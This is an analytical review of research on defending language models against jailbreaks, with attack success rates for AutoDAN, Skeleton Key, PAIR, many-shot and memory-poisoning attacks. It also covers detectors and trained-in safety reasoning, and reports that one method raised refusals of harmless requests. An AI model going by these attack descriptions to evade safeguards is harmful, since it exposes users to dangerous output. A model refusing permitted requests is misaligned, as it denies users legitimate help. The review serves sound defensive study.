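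where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\beta_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The answer moves towards the better guess and away from the worse one, and $\beta_2$ makes the move larger when the current answer is close to the worse guess. If the better guess is 4, the worse is 10, the current answer is 9 and $\eta$ is 0.1, then $\beta_2$ is almost 1 and the answer moves to about 7.8.

Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out this step from the prompt alone. Transformers use attention, which lets each position in a text draw on others, and they run several copies of it, called heads, in parallel. For two guesses, two heads are enough. One picks out the better-rated guess and the other averages both. For $N$ guesses, the construction uses $N-1$ layers with three heads each.

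This proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that a chatbot's training produces them. Small transformers trained on the toy task, however, behaved much as the theory suggests. Adding layers improved the results up to about 15 layers, and replacing the ratings with random numbers made the answers worse.

Whether self-correction works should therefore depend on the quality of the criticism. Jailbreaks suit this method because models judged their own answers correctly nearly every time. On Vicuna-7B, self-correction reduced the success rates of the two search-based attacks to 1% or less. AutoDAN's success rate fell to 29%, compared with 86% for the fixed refusals. A likely reason is that a model can recognise a harmful answer more easily than a well-disguised request. However, the model has to write two answers and a criticism instead of a single answer.

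In a separate test on social bias, a model with 1.8 billion parameters couldn't improve its answers even when the criticism was accurate, and models relying on their own criticism got worse after about one round. Wei's 2026 paper on reasoning models extends the idea by treating the model's own reasoning as context.

### Fetching examples that fit the attack

A fixed set of example refusals can fail against an unfamiliar attack, as had already happened with AutoDAN. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that Microsoft described in 2024. Fixed refusals lowered Skeleton Key's average attack success rate across three models only from 53% to 41%, and raised it from 43% to 48% on one of the three, Qwen2.5.

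Their method, Safety Context Retrieval, chooses the refusals separately for each request. It starts with a pool of 50,000 plain harmful requests and safe responses to them. When developers discover a new jailbreak, they apply it to a batch of harmful requests, pair each result with a refusal, and add the pairs to the pool. When a user sends a message, a second model turns it into a list of numbers that reflects its content, finds the stored requests with the most similar lists, and puts up to four of them in the prompt with their refusals.

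The search works even when the right examples are rare. For Skeleton Key and one other attack, adding 8 to 16 examples was enough for the retrieval model to find the right kind of example almost every time. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed refusals | Retrieved refusals |
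|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred string | 34.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| In-context attack, 50 demonstrations | 45.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the request) | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP (the same, with several lines of attack) | 29.8% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Translation | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting and disguise) | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

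The last three attacks stand in for new ones, but the pool already held 100 examples of each when the test began. The results therefore measure how well the method works after developers have noticed an attack and added examples of it to the pool. When users first try a new attack, the method would have only the original pool to draw on.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from retrieval. In the new method's prompt, an instruction to answer safely and ethically comes before the examples, and the experiments don't test that instruction alone. Using four retrieved examples instead of two lowered the average ASR on the two hardest attacks only from 18.5% to 16.2%, so the instruction may account for part of the gain.

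Ordinary performance stayed about the same on average. General-knowledge scores didn't change, and school mathematics scores fell by about a point. The paper mistakenly describes a fall in Llama-3.1's mathematics score from 82.3% to 80.2% as an improvement. Coding scores moved in opposite directions, by four points for Llama-3.1 and nearly twelve for Qwen2.5, so that test is too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

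In Chen and colleagues' tests on a small model, adding the retrieval model roughly doubled the memory needed, from about 30 to 60 gigabytes, and increased the running time by two-thirds. These measurements don't support their description of the extra computing as negligible. The relative increase would be smaller for a company that runs a much larger model or shares one retrieval model between several models.

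### Outside tests in 2026

Wei, Wang and Li (2026) is the TPAMI version that Mo's homepage lists, so the original paper has now passed peer review. It keeps the attack, the defence and the theory, and puts more weight on using them at scale. Two other groups tested related defences the same year. (The Wang and Chen who lead them are not Wei's co-authors.)

The first group, also at Peking University, studied the effect of combining demonstrations with written safety instructions. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a role prompt, which describes the model as a safe assistant, with a task prompt, which describes its task as giving safe answers. They added three demonstrations to each, either refusals or harmless questions with answers, and tried six hand-written jailbreaks.

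On AdvBench, Qwen-7B gave safe responses 94.6% of the time with the role prompt, and adding refusals raised this to 99.1%. With the task prompt, adding harmless demonstrations lowered the rate from 96.5% to 75.3%, below the 79.0% with no defence.

Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help role prompts and hurt task prompts. The evidence is stronger for the harm to task prompts. Their AdvBench averages include a reasoning model for task prompts but omit it for role prompts, where it did badly. When both averages cover only the same four non-reasoning models, demonstrations lower the task-prompt average by about 7 points and raise the role-prompt average by about 1 or 2. Across all four test sets, with the reasoning model included, the gain for role prompts becomes a loss of under one point, which is much smaller than the variation between models.

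Their explanation is that demonstrations draw the model's attention away from the instructions. But the two prompts are about equally long and sit in the same place, so the distraction should weaken both. The experiment also never uses refusals alone, so it doesn't test Wei's defence by itself. The result matters for Safety Context Retrieval because its prompt begins with a task instruction and then adds examples, the combination that did worst here.

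The second group studied very long attacks. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a single refusal after the user's harmful request, just before the model's reply. On Llama-3.1, an attack with many harmful demonstrations succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 55.0% with Wei's defence using ten refusals, and 4.2% with the single refusal at the end.

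The refusal's effect depended almost entirely on its position. The same refusal left the ASR at 58.0% when it came at the start of the prompt and 42.5% when it came in the middle. Wei's theorem can't explain this because it depends only on the number of demonstrations, not their order. Under the theorem, one refusal could cancel 32 harmful examples only if it had as much weight as all of them together, and then it would work equally well at the start.

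Chen and colleagues offer a different theory, in which harmful demonstrations act like a brief round of harmful training. They tracked the model's representation of a request, the list of numbers that encodes it inside the network. As they increased the number of harmful demonstrations from 1 to 16, the representation moved steadily from the region for harmful requests to the region for harmless ones. They argue that the refusal pushes it back. Their theory doesn't explain the effect of position either, since their formula adds the two pushes together. These models also process text from left to right, so text after a request can't change how the model encoded it. A simpler possibility is that the latest example has the most influence on what the model writes next.

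The data also suggest that each harmful example has much less effect than in the worked example above. For Qwen2.5, the ASR rose from 22.0% to 39.5% as the attack grew from 32 demonstrations to 256. If $P_H$ always complied, $\Delta$ would be about 0.004, not the assumed 2. This estimate is rough, partly because the paper also reports 39.5% for 32 demonstrations, and the two figures for 32 can't both be right.

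The refusal at the end had little effect on harmless requests. Llama-3.1 wrongly refused 9.2% of them on one test, up from 9.0%, and its mathematics score fell by 0.3 points. The refusal also cut the success rate of two attacks that build up gradually over a conversation to 0.0% on all four models, including GPT-4o, where one of them had succeeded every time. None of the tested attacks was designed to get around the final refusal, for instance by telling the model in advance to ignore whatever follows the request.

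## Defending and testing language models, 2024 to 2026

Wei's 2023 defence used example refusals chosen by hand. Prompt Adversarial Tuning, a NeurIPS 2024 paper by Mo, Wei and two colleagues, instead uses a search program to write a short prefix that goes in front of the user's message. The program finds a string of text that makes the model comply with harmful requests, adjusts the prefix until the model refuses again, and repeats. The search also includes harmless requests so that the prefix doesn't make the model refuse everything. The method is adversarial training applied to the prefix instead of the whole network.

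At the same conference, Yihao Zhang, Wei and colleagues presented Adversarial Representation Engineering, which does change the network. They train a small classifier to recognise a concept, such as refusal, in the model's representations, then adjust the model's parameters until the classifier detects the concept, and repeat both steps. The method can make a model refuse more or less often. Wei also co-wrote several papers on jailbreak attacks in these years.

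### Fine-tuning without losing refusals

Companies often fine-tune an aligned model for a task of their own, and this can weaken its refusals even when every training example is harmless. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, looked for the cause in the gradient, which gives the direction in which each training step moves the parameters. They measured safety with the loss

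$$L_{\text{safe}} = L(W, D_{\text{safe}}) - L(W, D_{\text{harmful}}),$$

where $W$ stands for the parameters, $D_{\text{safe}}$ pairs harmful requests with safe responses, and $D_{\text{harmful}}$ pairs them with harmful answers. A step that increases $L_{\text{safe}}$ makes the model more likely to comply.

They fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests with helpful answers, and compared the direction that improved performance on the task with the direction that increased $L_{\text{safe}}$. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was above 0.3 in many layers and at many stages of training. Two random directions in such a large space would have a similarity of almost exactly 0, so learning the harmless task pushed the model towards harmful answers. A likely reason is that Alpaca trains the model to answer every request. But directions with a similarity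 of 0.3 are still about 73 degrees apart, so a method could remove the harmful part of a step and keep most of the useful part.

Safety-Aware Probing tries to do this by adding a list of numbers $v_j$ to the output of selected layers during fine-tuning. Each training step first uses the paired safe and harmful responses to adjust these numbers so that they capture the directions that matter for safety. It then trains the parameters on the task with the numbers in place. This is meant to stop harmful changes to the parameters from also improving the task score. The method borrows from sharpness-aware minimization, which also trains a network under a deliberately chosen disturbance.

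Averaged over three models, the harmful score (lower is safer) was 32.5% before fine-tuning, 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.1% with the new method. The new method also learned from safety examples, however. SafeInstr, which only mixes such examples into the training data, reached 26.2%, so the steering itself may account for about three points of the improvement. The method helped more when a quarter of the training data was harmful. Llama-2's score fell from 30.9% to 29.1% in that test, while with other defences it rose to between 32.2% and 39.4%. The method needs more computation per training step than ordinary fine-tuning.

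### Detecting harmful requests from the inside

*ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2025) applies Wei's early work on automata to the safety of LLMs. An automaton for an RNN needs a separate table of moves between states for each word, which is impractical with an LLM's huge vocabulary. ReGA uses a single table for all words and has only 32 states.

To build it, Wei and colleagues run 256 safe examples from Alpaca and 64 harmful ones from AdvBench through the model, each with and without its response. They record the representation at the middle layer and find the eight directions along which it varies most. Each input's position along those directions gives eight numbers, which a clustering program uses to sort the inputs into 32 states. A state's safety score is the share of its examples that are safe. They build the table of moves between states from safe examples only, so an unusual move is a warning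 sign.

To judge a new input, ReGA adds the safety scores of the last few states to the probabilities of the moves between them. In one example with Vicuna, the request was for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. The last five states scored 0.92, 0.92, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.12, and the moves between them had probabilities of 0.88, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.00. The total of about 4.8 is below the threshold of 5.34, so ReGA blocks the request. (The paper gives three states as the default, but three states and two moves can't add up to more than 5, so the example must use a different setting.)

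ReGA scored a random safe request higher than a random harmful one 97.5% of the time on new examples from Alpaca and AdvBench, averaged over six models. On datasets it had not learned from, it caught an average of 87% of harmful inputs and passed 97% of ordinary ones. It caught only 53% of harmful inputs with Koala, an older and weaker chatbot, compared with an average of 94% with the other five models.

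Three months later, Wei co-wrote *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which casts doubt on this kind of result. The team trained simple detectors on the representations of seven models. The detectors were right more than 98% of the time on new requests from the collections used in training, but between 0% and 43% of the time on harmful requests from other collections. One detector for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 99.4% to 0.4%, far worse than guessing. It had learned to tell its two training collections apart, and it classed the new harmful requests with the harmless collection.

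Wang and colleagues then examined what the detectors had learned. A much older kind of program that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well on familiar data, usually with more than 95% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful requests, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The detectors classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless sentences correctly. When GPT-4o also rephrased the sentences, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Detectors also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test set with questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

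Wang and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely on trigger words and on the typical form of an instruction. The evidence about form is a little weaker than it looks, because they asked GPT-4o for substitutes that resemble the original words and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". A model may treat that as a misspelling of the harmful request, and rephrasing would remove the resemblance as well as the sentence pattern. The false alarms on XSTest don't have this problem, because its questions are natural English.

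The same criticism could apply to ReGA. It uses a middle layer, where the simple detectors also failed. It takes all its safe examples from one collection and all its harmful ones from another, so the directions along which these inputs vary most could reflect topic or wording as easily as harm. Wang and colleagues didn't test ReGA, and they class it as a "guard model", separate from the methods they criticise.

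ReGA, however, avoided the collapse on unfamiliar data and still caught 87% of harmful inputs. Its training data may have helped, since Alpaca and AdvBench both consist largely of instructions, which makes sentence form less useful for telling them apart. Trigger words could still explain the result, because none of the eight unfamiliar collections concentrates on harmless requests with alarming words. Running ReGA on XSTest and the bread-for-bomb sentences would test this directly.

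### Measuring how thorough a safety test is

Software engineers check a set of tests by measuring coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. In *RACC* (called RACA in an earlier version), Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapt this idea to jailbreak tests. They run 100 harmful prompts through a model and find the 64 directions along which its representations vary most. The coverage of a test set depends on how many of these directions its prompts activate.

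Three of the six criteria measure individual directions by counting those that at least one prompt activates strongly, those that rank among some prompt's top two, and the levels of strength that the prompts reach. The other three measure combinations by counting the pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together, the clusters of similar prompts that the test set reaches, and the clusters for which it includes a case far from the centre.

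Older coverage measures count active neurons whether or not they relate to safety. The table shows how much average coverage rose on three models when Wei and colleagues added different prompts to two sets of harmful requests.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
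| Rewordings of requests already in the set | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

RACC's clearest advantage is that harmless requests add almost nothing to its score. One version also ranked useful prompts above others more often than the neuron measures did. In a pool where half the prompts were harmless or repetitive, 75% of its top half were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron measures and about 50% expected by chance.

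The evidence that RACC gives extra credit for jailbreaks is weaker. When Wei and colleagues varied RACC's settings on Vicuna and SorryBench, five of the six criteria gave successful jailbreaks no more credit than ordinary harmful requests at any setting. The paper's text claims that several of these five did give jailbreaks more credit.

The finding about trigger words affects RACC. The prompt that added the most to its count of paired directions was a question about how the assistant protects user data from hackers, and the one that added the most to its count of unusual cases was a question about solo sex. Neither request is harmful, but the benchmark they come from labels them toxic, so the benchmark is partly at fault. The harmless requests in the table came from Alpaca, which has few alarming words, so their low scores don't show that RACC distinguishes a mention of hackers from a request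 to hack.

A false alarm has milder consequences in RACC, where it wastes a place in a test, than in a detector such as ReGA, where it blocks a user. RACC also finds its directions using only harmful prompts, because it is meant to measure how varied those prompts are. A direction that only tracks whether a prompt mentions weapons can still be useful for that.

### How much safe reasoning is enough

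Large reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and a jailbreak can succeed even when those thoughts include a warning. The RAPO paper, which Wei led from Shanghai AI Laboratory, attributes this to warnings that are too short for the attack. Wei and colleagues treat the model's thoughts as context that steers its answer, as in the earlier theory of self-correction. They argue that safe reasoning, the part that judges whether a request is harmful, must get longer as the request is disguised in more complex ways.

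Their theorem describes a request as the average of one harmful goal and $k$ harmless distractions, such as a story or a coding task. The undisguised goal would get a safety score of $\delta$, which is just enough for a refusal. The distractions dilute the score to $\delta/(k+1)$. Each step of safe reasoning raises it again, and the number of steps $t$ needed for a refusal is

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{\delta}{\eta(1-\delta)}\,k,$$

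where $\eta$ is the strength of each step. Suppose $\delta$ and $\eta$ are both 0.5. With four distractions, the score starts at 0.1 and each step adds 0.05, so the model needs eight steps to reach 0.5. With nine distractions, it needs 18.

The proof makes the generous assumption that each step corrects the original error as if the other steps had not happened. In the first example, this raises the score for the undisguised goal to 2.5, although the steps are only meant to teach a score of 1. If each step corrected only the remaining error, the score would level off at 1. The score for the disguised request would then never exceed 0.2, so no amount of reasoning would be enough. The theorem also assumes that the harmful goal has already been identified in every safe-reasoning step, which is the difficult part when the disguise is good.

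The experiments give more direct support. Wei and colleagues tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, on StrataSword, a set of jailbreaks at three levels of complexity. Length is in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| StrataSword level | Average length of thoughts | Safe reasoning when the model refused | Safe reasoning when the attack worked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
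| 1 | 371 tokens | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| 2 | 712 tokens | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| 3 | 1,096 tokens | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

As attacks became more complex, the share of safe reasoning fell and the attack success rate rose. Refusals had an estimated 200, 300 and 270 tokens of safe reasoning at the three levels, based on multiplying the shares by the average lengths. The amount of safe reasoning therefore didn't shrink, but the rest of the thinking grew much faster.

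The comparison between refusals and successful attacks is partly circular. A sentence counted as safe reasoning if it contained a string such as "harm", "risk", "avoid" or "cannot". A model that is already going to refuse will produce such words anyway, so they may reflect the refusal rather than cause it.

### Training a model to match its caution to the attack

RAPO, short for Risk-Aware Preference Optimization, begins with a supervised warm-up on 400 jailbreaks from StrataSword and 400 harmless requests. The model writes a safety analysis of each request, using two or three sentences for a simple request, four to six for an indirect one and at least eight for a complex one, then continues reasoning and gives its answer. Training on these texts teaches the model to put its safe reasoning first, in a separate paragraph that a program can easily find.

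The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each request and training favours those with higher rewards. There are two rewards:

- The risk-aware reward is 1 if the safe reasoning suits the complexity of the request, 0 if it is too short or too long, and −1 if it isn't about safety.
- The general reward is 1 for refusing a harmful request or properly answering a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

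The judge for both is the original model before training, given special instructions. This avoids the cost of a stronger outside judge, but it means the model that needs better safety judgement is also grading that judgement. The instructions also rely heavily on length. They treat a one-sentence request as simple and a request of several paragraphs as complex, and they call for more than eight sentences of safe reasoning for a complex one. Much of the reward therefore goes to long analyses of long requests, whatever their quality.

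The final tests used a separate classifier, so the judge's mistakes can't directly inflate the results below. WildJailbreak is a varied collection of jailbreaks, and MMLU-Pro is a difficult exam across many subjects. Each cell gives the figures before and after RAPO.

| Model | ASR on WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest requests not answered | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% → 7.4% | 0.8% → 9.6% | 63.0% → 60.3% |
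| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9% → 15.8% | 2.4% → 8.8% | 41.9% → 41.1% |
| DeepSeek distilled model, 1.5B | 68.7% → 5.6% | 4.0% → 6.4% | 31.2% → 30.3% |

The best competing method, IPO, which trains a model on corrected versions of its unsafe reasoning, left the attack success rate between 16.9% and 20.7%. RAPO lowered exam scores by at most 2.7 points, but it also made models less willing to answer harmless requests that sound alarming. Qwen3-8B failed to answer about one in 125 of these requests before RAPO and about one in ten after it.

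WildJailbreak is also a fairly favorable test, because 300 of the training prompts came from the same project. But the improvement carried over to disguised requests from SorryBench, where the DeepSeek model's attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 5.7%. Attacks that repeatedly rewrite the prompt succeeded 14% to 19% of the time against the two smaller models. The attacking model was the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, so a stronger one would probably succeed more often.

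Wei and colleagues also tested the parts of RAPO separately on Qwen3-1.7B. The warm-up, which puts safe reasoning first, cut the ASR on WildJailbreak from 70.9% to 36.1% on its own. Adding only the general reward, which rewards the right final answer, brought it to 22.3%. Adding only the risk-aware reward, which rewards a suitable amount of reasoning, brought it to 34.4%, and adding both brought it to 15.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from the warm-up and the general reward. The risk-aware reward, the paper's central idea, lowered the ASR by another 6.5 points when added to them.

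### The case for studying agents

In the April 2025 position paper *On the Research Priority of Trustworthiness Risks in LLM-based Agents*, Wei, Li and colleagues set out what they thought safety researchers should work on next. An agent uses a language model as its "brain" to carry out tasks, such as shopping online or writing and running code. Its other parts gather information, take actions, and communicate with people or other agents. They argued that these other parts create dangers of their own, which researchers had neglected.

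To support the claim of neglect, Wei and colleagues counted paper titles at ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. Across all subjects, 724 titles mentioned LLMs and 181 mentioned agents, a ratio of 25%. In the area covering alignment, safety and privacy, the numbers were 133 and 17, a ratio of 13%. The measure is rough, since a paper about instructions hidden in web pages may concern agents without the word appearing in its title.

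The paper covers six kinds of risk: truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness, privacy and ethics. Some examples extend Wei's earlier work. For instance, an attacker could carry out the in-context attack without writing to the model directly, by planting harmful demonstrations in a memory that several agents share. In other examples, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may comply when it controls a web browser, or an agent may reveal private records from its database.

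The paper proposes defenses for the different parts of an agent. It proposes that developers filter what an agent retrieves, check its memory regularly, limit its permissions, and test its actions for safety as it runs. In a group of agents, one could monitor the others. Most of these proposals are directions for research, and the paper has no experiments to show how well they work.

The best objection is that the language model should come first, because it decides what the agent does, and many of the dangers would disappear if it stayed safe in every setting. Wei and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether training a single model can achieve this, and that protecting the agent's other parts is practical in the meantime. Some of their examples support a stronger reply, which is that even a perfectly well-behaved model will repeat a falsehood planted in the only source it consults, and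 can't protect a database that an attacker reaches by another route. The objection is more convincing for harmful actions, which the model could refuse, and Wei's own work on fine-tuning, detection and reasoning has mostly focused on the model.

A second objection, that researchers already pay enough attention to agents, has become stronger since 2025. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updated its research priorities partly because autonomous agents are becoming more capable and more widely used. But the organisers of *Agents in the Wild*, a 2026 ICLR workshop, still describe the safety problems particular to agents as underexplored, though saying so helps them justify the workshop.
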